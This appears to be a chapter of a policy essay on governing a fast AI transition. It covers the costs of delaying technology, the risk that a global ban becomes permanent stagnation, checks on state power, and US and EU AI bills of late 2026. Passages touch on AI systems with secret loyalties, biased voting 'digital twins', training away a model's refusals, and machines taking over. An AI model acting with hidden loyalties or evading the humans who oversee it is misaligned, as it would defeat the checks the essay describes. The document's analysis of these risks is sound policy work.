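
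Mokyr describes how a society decides whether to adopt an invention with a simple formula:

decision = αM + βA + (1 − α − β)V

M is the market's decision, A is the decision of some authority, such as a parliament or a panel of experts, and V is the result of a popular vote. The weights can stand for the share of cases that each one decides. A machine that earned 40 people $1,000 each and cost another 60 people $200 each would bring a net gain of $28,000, so a market would adopt it, but a majority would vote against it. The winners could pay the losers and still gain, but Mokyr thinks this rarely happens directly, since the losers are hard to identify. He sees welfare and farm subsidies partly as a rough substitute. If so, cushioning people's losses makes stagnation less likely as well as reducing hardship.

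The owners of old machines seldom resist new ones, because they can buy them. For example, British mill owners with valuable sites for water power bought steam engines. But a skilled worker cannot sell an obsolete skill and buy another, and learning gets harder with age. Europe's craft guilds existed partly to train and insure such workers, but many came to control prices, methods and entry to the trade. Fixed prices prevented inventors from underselling their competitors, and prescribed methods made many improvements illegal. In 1855 the Viennese cabinetmakers' guild sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a new way to make bentwood furniture, because he was not a registered cabinetmaker. The suit failed only because the court declared his workshop an "Imperial privileged factory".

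Some resistance to new technology is useful. In *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, Mokyr (1997) suggests that American aircraft makers changed their designs so often after the First World War that they probably delayed a cheap standard plane. The historian S. R. Epstein also defended the guilds for passing technical knowledge from one generation to the next. But a singularity would threaten many more skills at once than the steam engine did, including those of the lawyers and officials who help write the rules.

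### Accidents are easier to see than missing benefits

A regulator can make the mistake of approving a harmful drug or of delaying a good one. Suppose a new drug would save 5,000 lives a year, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 20,000 people. Two more years of trials would reveal the defect. On average, the trials would prevent 1,000 deaths from the defect, but 10,000 people would die waiting for the drug. An agency that cared only about saving lives would approve the drug now.

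The agency's staff have good reason to wait. If they approve the drug and it kills people, the victims' families will blame them, but if they wait, few relatives of the 10,000 people who die of the disease will think of the agency, because those people were already ill. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an American drug official, had refused to approve it, and President Kennedy gave her a well-deserved medal. Officials don't get that kind of recognition for approving a good drug a year early. Mokyr observes that such disasters, though small compared with the benefits of medical progress, create a constant demand for official assurances of safety.

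Companies tend to err in the opposite direction, so removing the regulator would not solve the problem. The regulator's bias also depends on survivors who can complain, so an agency might be too strict about ordinary accidents and still too lax about a danger that could kill everyone.

### Surveillance and unusual work

Original research often looks odd to outsiders, so a system that screens for suspicious purchases or experiments will flag an inventor more often than someone who does routine work. Even if an officer clears her within minutes, she may choose a more conventional project next time.

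The best evidence on the economic effects of surveillance comes from East Germany. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial informers, or one for every 85 people, besides its regular staff. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) studied what happened after reunification in the places where the Stasi had spied most.

A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. But the Stasi's district offices also differed in how heavily they relied on informers, so neighboring counties could have quite different numbers of informers just because a district border ran between them. The economists therefore compared counties along such borders and used an instrumental variable, a method that isolates the differences in spying that came from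 the administrative system.

People in the more heavily spied-on counties trusted one another and public institutions less, long after the Stasi had gone. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. An earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), reported fewer patents per person. The patent finding is weaker evidence than the others because the abstract of the published article does not repeat it.

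These results suggest that the economic damage from spying continues after the spying ends, probably in part because people who distrust strangers are less willing to do business with them. The results are weaker evidence about invention, because most self-employed people are not inventors and the study measured the lasting effects of surveillance, not what people avoided while the Stasi was watching. A surveillance state may also encourage the inventions it wants to buy, such as facial recognition in China, while discouraging the rest.

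### Cardwell's law and rival states

The historian Donald Cardwell observed that no country has stayed highly inventive for long. Mokyr named this Cardwell's law and offered an explanation in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress* (1994). In his simulation, groups that expect to lose from innovation keep trying to use politics to suppress it. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy eventually stagnates and cannot recover. When several economies compete, the law no longer holds for the world as a whole, even if it would hold for each economy alone.

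Suppose a country has a 5% chance in each decade of permanently shutting out new technology. After 500 years, the chance that it is still open is about 8%. With ten such countries, the chance that at least one is still open is about 55%, but all ten will eventually close.

Now suppose that a closed country has a 20% chance each decade of reopening, because it sees its neighbors getting richer or fears their armies. About 80% of the countries will then be open at any time, and the chance that all ten are closed at once is roughly one in ten million. Rivals therefore protect progress mainly by giving closed countries a reason to reopen.

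David Hume made a similar argument in 1742. He thought learning did best among neighboring independent states, because they tried to outdo one another and their small territories limited the power of their rulers. An inventor could also move to another state. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage, so he went to Spain.

Cardwell's law is less certain than its name suggests. The United States has been highly inventive for well over a century, and historians can disagree about when a country's creative period ended. Central control does not always prevent invention. China's centralized state developed cast iron and printing long before Europe did, according to the Publishers Weekly review of economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey's book *How Progress Ends*.

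Frey argues that decentralization helps people explore new technologies, while bureaucracy helps a country use them on a large scale. Progress stalls when institutions that suited one task fail to adapt to the other, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of *How Progress Ends* (2025). A government that is good at spreading a known technology might therefore be bad at finding the next one. The Gelber Prize jury, which shortlisted the book in 2026, thought the concentration of technology in both China and the United States could hinder innovation.

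### Did Japan and China really stop?

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns took control in the early 1600s, they restricted the manufacture and ownership of guns. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) presented this as proof that a society can renounce a military technology.

Japan kept its guns, however. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), the historian David Howell describes how farmers went on using them to protect crops from wild animals. Regional lords also had guns. Guns mostly stopped improving, and the rules were only one reason. Japan was largely at peace for more than two centuries, so there was little need for better guns. When American warships arrived in 1853, the government quickly began to rearm. The case still suggests that a government can help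 freeze a technology for a long time if demand is low and no rival is close.

China is usually said to have led the world in shipping until the Ming court abandoned seafaring. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven enormous fleets as far as East Africa, and then the voyages stopped. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argued that China's unity made this possible, because one court's decision could halt the whole country's fleets.

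But the Ming had banned private overseas trade in 1371, long before the voyages began, so the ban cannot by itself explain why they ended. The fleets cost a great deal and brought back more prestige than profit, while the government needed money to defend its northern border. Chinese merchants continued to sail illegally, and in 1567 the court legalized much of their trade. The Ming therefore ended a state program and the building of the largest ships, but Chinese seafaring continued. Diamond's narrower point about unity still holds, because China had no rival court that could fund another fleet.

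### Bans that ended and controls that lasted

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared someone might create a dangerous germ. The following February, scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as the work proved safer than scientists had feared. By 1982 people with diabetes could use insulin made by engineered bacteria.

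Germany's pause on nuclear power became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government shut the oldest reactors for three months. That summer, parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023. An earlier government had agreed to a phase-out in 2000, so the policy did not begin with the pause. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. They attributed most of these deaths to air pollution from coal plants that replaced some of the lost electricity, and few of the victims' families would have known to blame the phase-out.

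The United States never banned nuclear power, but its utilities did not start building any reactors between 1978 and 2013. In 1973 officials expected nuclear plants to supply more than half the country's electricity by 2000, but the plants have supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. Regulators kept adding requirements, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and costs rose steeply. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive, so regulation was not the only cause.

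The DNA pause covered a few kinds of experiment, and the people who ran it wanted to get back to work. They could also test many of their fears cheaply in a laboratory. Nuclear power had determined opponents, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. A pause in AI would involve both eager researchers and determined opponents, and we cannot tell from a few cases which side would win.

### When there is nowhere else to go

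Both nuclear cases left other countries free to continue. France kept most of its reactors, and China built many new ones. A world authority would remove this protection against a global halt. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a tightly enforced global ban on advanced AI could become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

Progress could halt without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but always wants to wait another minute. A world body might likewise postpone AI each time the agreed date arrived. Even officials with consistent preferences could keep delaying it. If those in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors may then prefer the same. Competition would probably prevent endless delay in a divided world, but a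 single body with wide discretion would not face that pressure.

Critics of Bostrom's earlier proposals for worldwide surveillance argue that a global surveillance state would enforce more stagnation than safety required, because a static society is easier to control. New industries create rich people who want political influence, as merchants and factory owners did in Europe. A world government could use its duty to stop dangerous inventions as an excuse to stop any invention that threatened its supporters. It would also have a reason to develop dangerous weapons for itself.

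Governments have reasons to want growth, since it pays for public services and makes rulers more popular. China's rulers have encouraged it while keeping a firm hold on power. But China's rulers also have foreign rivals, which a world government would not. The argument that control can halt progress is much stronger against an authority that can inspect any research than against a council that oversees only large clusters of chips.

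Giving up one technology also does not stop all the others. While American nuclear power stagnated between 1978 and 2023, average real income in the United States roughly doubled, and computers and medicine improved greatly. If people stopped developing general-purpose AI, they could still invent vaccines, batteries and better crops.

Unlike nuclear power, AI could speed up research in almost every field. If it could pack a century of progress into a decade, society would lose far more by giving it up than by giving up one source of electricity. A ban that affected only advanced AI would delay these gains but not halt progress, which could continue at the pace of recent decades. A halt would become more likely if enforcement spread to ordinary computers and then to other sciences.

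### What delay costs

The harm done by delay depends heavily on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) assumed that an advanced civilization could settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of people. Even on his more cautious estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion possible human lives. But if the future could last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose 1% of it, the same amount that a one-percentage-point higher chance of extinction would lose on average. Bostrom therefore concluded that someone who wants to create as many good lives as possible should accept a very long delay for even a small gain in safety.

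Bostrom's argument does not justify every kind of restraint, because he counted any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and permanent stagnation would qualify. If a world authority lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raised the risk of permanent stagnation by the same amount, his argument would give little reason to create the authority.

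In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026; not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) objects that AI is unlike an asteroid. An asteroid might leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and could settle the stars. Their doing so would not undo the terrible disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but the universe would not be left empty. He also doubts that anyone can predict how a delay would affect the world over billions of years.

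Barnett's first objection is convincing only if a civilization of machines would have much value. If the machines felt nothing, or filled the universe with something worthless, humanity's potential would still be lost. Barnett thinks machines could be conscious, and that a delay might only postpone their takeover. His second objection is harder to answer, though extinction is one of the few events that would certainly have lasting effects on humanity.

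Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. He says that nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die during the ten years. That number seems too high. Bostrom uses a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 620 million over ten years, and AI could not save all of those people. Barnett also believes that extinction by AI is very unlikely, and that people make technologies safer mainly by using them and fixing what goes wrong. This worked for cars and elevators, but no one would be left to learn from an accident that caused extinction.

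The economist Charles Jones put growth and extinction into one model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version, AI raises incomes by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and a planner decides how long to run it. The planner should continue as long as

value of a year of life / a year's consumption < growth rate / yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10% / 1%, or 10. A year of life is initially worth about six years' consumption, which is less than 10, so the planner begins. As people get richer, they value extra income less and staying alive more. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

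In Jones's model, a planner weighs the income growth from AI against a 1% yearly risk of extinction and chooses when to stop. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, the planner stops after 40 years, when incomes have risen about 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If the benefit of extra income fades somewhat faster, the planner stops after only four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never starts. Because these answers differ so much, the model is a poor guide to an actual stopping date. This version also assumes that waiting does not improve safety. Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI would also reduce deaths from other causes.

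Bostrom's 2026 paper builds on that last possibility. Unlike *Astronomical Waste*, it counts only people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and let them live about 1,400 more. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

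The condition holds for any risk below about 97%. Waiting becomes attractive if safety research is making progress. The best delay is then

delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (2.5%) and m₁ afterwards (about 0.07%). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

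If the risk is 20% today and research reduces it by only 1% a year, people should not wait, because too many would die before the technology became much safer. They should wait about eight months if research reduces the risk by 10% a year, just over three years if by 20%, and about 15 months if by 90%. Bostrom concludes that developers should generally move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years to test it before full use.

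Few people would accept a 96% chance that everyone dies in exchange for a small chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom's later calculations allow for such caution, which makes the best delay somewhat longer. He leaves future generations for another paper, though they are the main reason *Astronomical Waste* favors safety. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to the paper and calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

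### When restraint is worth it

These considerations fit into one rule. Restraint is worth it when

p × C > q × T + D

Here p is the amount by which restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe, and C is how bad the catastrophe would be. The variable q is the added risk of permanent tyranny or stasis, and T is how bad that would be. D is what is lost through delay.

In an invented example, a ten-year pause cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. If each percentage point of extinction risk counts as one point of loss, the pause prevents five points of loss. It also raises the risk of permanent tyranny or stasis by two percentage points, which adds one point of loss if that outcome is half as bad as extinction. The delay adds another point. Changing these numbers shows which ones matter.

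| Change to the example | Gain from less extinction risk | Loss from tyranny or stasis | Cost of delay | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 1 | +3 |
| The pause cuts extinction risk by only one point | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The pause adds ten points to the risk of tyranny or stasis | 5 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Tyranny or stasis is as bad as extinction | 5 | 2 | 1 | +2 |
| The pause lowers the risk of tyranny by two points | 5 | −1 | 1 | +5 |
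| The distant future outweighs everything else | 5 | 1 | almost 0 | +4 |
| Only people now alive count, and AI would let them live 1,400 years | 5 | 1 | 20 | −16 |

A pause could lower the risk of tyranny if the alternative were a race that left a few people in control of a superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues fear. The figure of 20 comes from Bostrom's death rate, at which about 22% of people now alive would die during the ten years. On the same assumptions, only a little over 2% would die during a one-year pause, so it would be worthwhile if it also removed five percentage points of extinction risk. These assumptions support Matthew Barnett's judgments of the two delays he considers, since ten points of safety outweigh a one-year delay and one point falls far short of justifying a ten-year delay.

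Nobody can estimate any of these risks to within a few percentage points, so the rule cannot settle the argument. But it does give a limit on how much risk the controls can add before a pause stops being worthwhile. In the original example, the limit is eight percentage points of added risk of permanent tyranny or stasis. If the pause reduces extinction risk by only two points instead of five, the limit falls to two.

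## Rules and institutions that keep control limited

Tyranny and stagnation are both more likely when nobody can challenge the people in charge. Governments still need enough power to handle the shocks of a singularity, because a weak government could not pay a basic income, inspect a data center or stop a private army. The public therefore has to keep enough power of its own to control the government.

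### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only where state and society are roughly balanced in power, and that few societies have managed this. They plot the power of the state against the power of society, meaning ordinary people's ability to organize, vote, strike, sue and refuse. Where the state is far stronger, they call it a "despotic Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Where society is far stronger, the Leviathan is "absent", and feuds, warlords or stifling local customs take its place. The corridor is the narrow region between these extremes.

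Inside the corridor, state and society grow together. When a state collects more taxes, people have more reason to demand a say, and once they have one, they are willing to let the state do more. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives industrialization as an example. Factories brought workers together, which made mass protest easier and repression harder. Democratic governments responded with social security and formal collective bargaining, which strengthened both the state and organized labor.

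*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2023), Acemoglu and Robinson's formal version of the theory, explains why this race continues only between near equals. Each side decides how much to invest in its own strength, and the stronger side wins each conflict unless luck reverses the result. If luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an extra 0.1 of strength changes the winner about 4% of the time when the sides are equally strong, but only about 0.5% of the time when one side is ahead by 2. With a gap that large, neither side has much reason to invest, so the gap tends to last.

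The same pressure can push countries in different directions, depending on where they start. War led Prussia's rulers to build an army and a tax system that overpowered the old assemblies. Swiss communities that already governed themselves built a common state to fight the Habsburgs. In Montenegro, clans fought the Ottomans for centuries without accepting much of a state. A country can also leave the corridor when each side comes to believe it cannot survive the other's victory, as happened in Germany before 1933.

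The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the present. No agreed measure of society's power exists, so a government cannot tell how close its country is to the edge. For AI, the theory mainly suggests asking which side gains strength from it first, and whether the other can catch up before the gap becomes permanent.

### How AI could upset the balance

Bullock and colleagues apply the theory to AI that can do any mental work people can. They look at individual decisions by officials, then whole agencies, then democratic politics.

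An official handling an unusual benefit claim uses discretion, or judgment about how a rule applies. Earlier research advised governments to automate only simple, repeatable decisions. Bullock and colleagues expect advanced AI to remove that limit, and they think decisions could become fairer. For instance, the American tax agency uses simple software to start audits of people who claim a credit for low-paid workers, because fixed rules are enough to check their returns. Black single mothers face a disproportionate share of these audits. A more capable system could also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

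But discretion also protects people from laws that nobody meant to enforce fully. Drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty crossing, and the police usually let them. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the company had to recall it. If AI enforced every law this strictly, a government could find a reason to punish almost anyone. Bullock and colleagues hope that strict enforcement would lead legislators to repeal bad laws. That seems likely for rules that annoy most voters, but less so for rules that hurt an unpopular minority.

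Mistakes would also spread further. In the late 2010s, Australia's government used an automated scheme known as "Robodebt" to demand welfare repayments from more than 400,000 people, using an unlawful calculation. No single clerk could have made an error on that scale. If many agencies used the same AI model, one fault could affect all of them, and nobody can punish a model as they would a negligent official.

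Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to build an agency out of AI. One is a single system that copies itself as needed and handles everything. The other keeps the separate offices of a traditional bureaucracy and puts an AI agent in each. The single system would be faster, but whoever controlled it would control the whole agency, and they suggest that this centralization may matter more than the other ways AI could lead agencies to do harm. Separate agents would preserve some internal checks, but only if they were independent of each other. If they all ran on one company's model, an AI auditor might share the blind spots, or even the secret loyalty, of the AI official it was checking.

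Elections could change too. Researchers have begun work on "digital twins", AI models that predict what a particular citizen would want. Bullock and colleagues suggest that if a twin were right 99% of the time, a citizen might reasonably let it represent her in decisions she had no time to study. But whoever controlled the underlying model could decide close votes by biasing the other 1%. Suppose 50.4% of voters support a proposal. If the twins' errors are random, it still passes with about 50.39%. If a bias in the model switches the votes of 1% of all voters from yes to no, it fails with 49.4%.

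Even accurate twins could weaken the Red Queen effect. Citizens limit a government partly through their ability to organize, and people who have left politics to software for years may lack the contacts or experience to hold a mass protest if a leader cancels an election.

Bullock and colleagues also warn that a state could become too weak to govern. If people and companies adopted AI faster than government agencies did, they could invent identities, design tax shelters and hide payments faster than officials could trace them. Billions of AI agents acting for their owners might produce more activity than a government could follow. People who no longer trust the state to keep order may accept anyone who can. In southern Afghanistan in 1994, many people at first welcomed the Taliban for driving out warlords who had been robbing travelers at checkpoints.

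Buying AI will not by itself make a government strong. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department whose software identified some companies as fake. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

These scenarios are plausible, but they cannot show which way AI will push a particular country. That may depend on how strong the country's state and society are when the change begins, as with war in early modern Europe.

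### Expiry dates, divided authority and courts

A safeguard is of little use if the people it restrains can disable it, especially in an emergency, when they have the best excuse to do so.

An expiry date ends a power unless someone acts to keep it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until 2020, when it failed to agree on another extension and they lapsed. Expiry dates work poorly if voters do not know how the government is using the powers up for renewal. The government had used one of these two provisions to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, but the public did not learn this until 2013.

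Who decides on renewal also matters. Under a 1976 law, an American state of emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than 45 years. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that decision, as Donald Trump did in 2019.

South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the members. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed raising the threshold with successive extensions, up to 80%. This would let a minority end emergency powers that the majority had grown used to. But it would not have stopped President Bukele from extending El Salvador's state of emergency, because his party and its allies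 won 57 of the legislature's 60 seats in 2024.

Expiry dates also help prevent stagnation, but a necessary control might lapse if the legislature deadlocks over renewing it. The legislature could reduce this risk by setting longer terms for narrow powers, such as keeping a register of chips, than for powers over people.

Another safeguard is to require several bodies to agree. Suppose a would-be tyrant has a 10% chance of gaining control of each of three bodies, and each also has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing when action is needed. If all three must agree, the tyrant succeeds 0.1% of the time, but the bodies block necessary action 27% of the time. If any two are enough, both figures are 2.8%.

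This calculation assumes that the bodies fail independently, but one party may win control of all three in a single election. State governments are more independent of Washington than two federal agencies are of each other. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress on the most advanced AI, made use of this independence. According to a summary from the office of Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, both state attorneys general and the federal attorney general could enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A president who told federal lawyers to ignore a friendly company's violations could not give the same order to California. In an emergency, however, leaders will say there is no time for several approvals, and legislatures may believe them.

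Courts can stop a government without winning a vote. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, and he returned the mills. But in 1944 the same Court had upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes, so judges do not reliably resist a government in wartime. If technology changed ten times as fast as before, it would also change as much during an eight-week case as it used to in a year and a half.

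Judges need to hear from someone with a reason to object. The secret court that oversees American intelligence surveillance normally heard only from the government. From 1979 to 2012, it rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications, although it required changes to others before approving them. In 2015 Congress provided for outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases. Governments can also weaken a court by replacing its judges, as Bukele's allies did in El Salvador.

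### Inspections that reveal very little

Controls on chips threaten liberty less than controls on people do, but an authority that can switch off chips could disable those of its opponents. One precaution would be to have one body keep the register of chips and require another to approve any shutdown.

Inspectors could check a small random sample of chips instead of every one. If the world had ten million H100s and a large training run used 23,000 of them, checking 1,300 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one from the run. They would still miss unregistered chips.

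The check could also reveal little about the model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched. No one could reconstruct the model from a fingerprint alone.

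*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a more discreet inspection, which would confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. The owner secretly loads some detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would make when neutrons pass through it. A genuine warhead fills in the negative and leaves a uniform blank, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on the warhead and which to use on one they already know to be genuine, so an owner who loaded a false negative to hide a fake would run a high risk of being caught.

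Bullock and colleagues favor similar methods for personal data. For example, an agency could confirm that someone qualifies for a benefit without seeing the rest of their records.

Such methods should survive an emergency better than a legal promise to ignore private information, because a government can cancel the promise with one decree but cannot use information the detectors never collected. It could still replace the detectors with more intrusive ones. Companies or rival states that took part in the inspections would have a good chance of noticing, but ordinary citizens might not.

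### Letting citizens watch the government

David Brin thought trying to hide from surveillance was hopeless. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin preferred the second city because people could catch officials who abused their power. Access to the cameras would also help people whom the system had wrongly flagged, since they could see what the police had seen.

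The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *The Myth of the 'Transparent Society'* (2008) that information is more useful to people who already have power. If a police officer demands to see your identification, seeing his does not help you much, because only he has the power to arrest. Two-way transparency therefore depends on courts, newspapers or elections that can punish the misconduct citizens discover.

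Video can make a large difference when those institutions work. In May 2020 the Minneapolis police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident. A teenager had filmed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Cameras that the police control seem to do less. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock studied more than 2,000 officers in Washington, D.C., for *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019) and found no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints.

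For government AI, two-way transparency could mean publishing which agencies use which models and for what purpose, and letting independent auditors read the models' instructions. Community Notes on the social network X, which Bullock and colleagues praise, is a partial precedent. Users add corrections to posts, and an algorithm favors corrections that people with different political views find helpful. X publishes the algorithm, so anyone can check how it works.

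Governments can defeat this safeguard by classifying the records, and they are most likely to do so in an emergency. The NSA's secret examination of unreleased models is a small example. A law that made agencies publish each decision after, say, six months would be safer than permanent secrecy, because the details would be less useful to attackers by then and voters could still punish abuses.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

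*Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), proposes building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person they work for tells them to. It calls machines that would carry out illegal orders "AI henchmen". The proposal matters most for agents that do government work.

An AI would often have difficulty determining what the law required. When President Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, soldiers had to decide what to do that night, but the Constitutional Court did not remove him until four months later. An AI in their position could refuse to take drastic steps, such as arresting legislators, until a court had ruled. But an AI that waited whenever the law was unclear might fail to stop a real attack.

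Governments can also change the law. Erdoğan's emergency decrees had the force of law, so an AI that followed every valid decree would have helped him. Its designers could instead have it put certain rights above any decree, but they would be choosing those rights, and voters might reasonably want a say in that choice.

Whoever trains a model can retrain it, and anyone with a copy of its weights can try to train away its refusals. A government that dislikes one company's limits can also buy from another. A duty to refuse would be reliable in an emergency only if it applied to every supplier and people outside the chain of command had to approve changes to military and police models. Outside experts would also have to test the models for secret loyalties.

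### The measures of late 2026

At the start of autumn, the United States was relying on company promises rather than laws. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Its main elements are internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

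The accord's name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including today's chatbots. An executive order introduced the name across federal agencies (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

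*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals available to Congress by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on independent organizations to test models, whereas SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

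Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

Under the European Union's AI Act, which is already in force, the European Commission can restrict the sale of a general-purpose AI model or have the model withdrawn when the Commission considers this necessary and appropriate. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangers. The company affected can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the Commission does not need a court's approval before acting.

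The next table compares these measures. Its entries for the three bills in Congress are based on Hashim and colleagues, and a dash marks a point that their comparison does not cover. American courts can normally review an agency's decisions even if a law does not mention court review.

| Measure | Who may block a model | On what proof | How soon | Who checks that power | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
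| White House accord | No one | None, since it gives no power to block | Outside auditors by December 31, 2026 | Boards and auditors check the companies | It is voluntary, so companies can abandon it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Federal government | That the model is dangerous | – | Courts; independent organizations do the testing | – |
| MONITOR Act | Federal government, by withholding approval | The developer must obtain approval first | – | Courts; independent organizations do the testing | – |
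| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Secretary | That the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months | Courts | – |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Only after the court agrees | The court, before the block | – |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That it considers a restriction necessary and appropriate | In force since August 2, 2026 | EU courts, after the decision | No, but the Commission must review the Act regularly |

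The biggest practical difference is who stands to lose from delay. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until the developer wins approval, so the developer loses money while it waits. Anthropic's draft lets a company keep offering a model while the government tries to persuade a court, so the public bears the risk if the model is dangerous.

The proposals also differ on how far they would override state AI laws. A Senate draft from September would have overridden them (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic's draft would override some of them, though the company said it would rewrite that wording. The July version of FRONTIER limited the override to three functions (*Congress moves at tech pace*, LessWrong). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, so authority would stay partly divided between the states and the federal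 government.

### Are these measures too weak?

The bills' timing alone is a serious problem if the transition is fast. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but call its 18-month delay its biggest problem. If technology changed three times as fast as before, those 18 months would bring as much change as four and a half years did before. Claude's estimated share of Anthropic's research rose sharply over six months in 2026. The bills also have to start again if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

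SAFE covers the activity that could cause an intelligence explosion. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, as well as before it sold them. The Commerce Department's AI testing center, CAISI, could make companies limit how fast their models' abilities grew and keep people in charge of the research. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The EU's powers are weaker here because the AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

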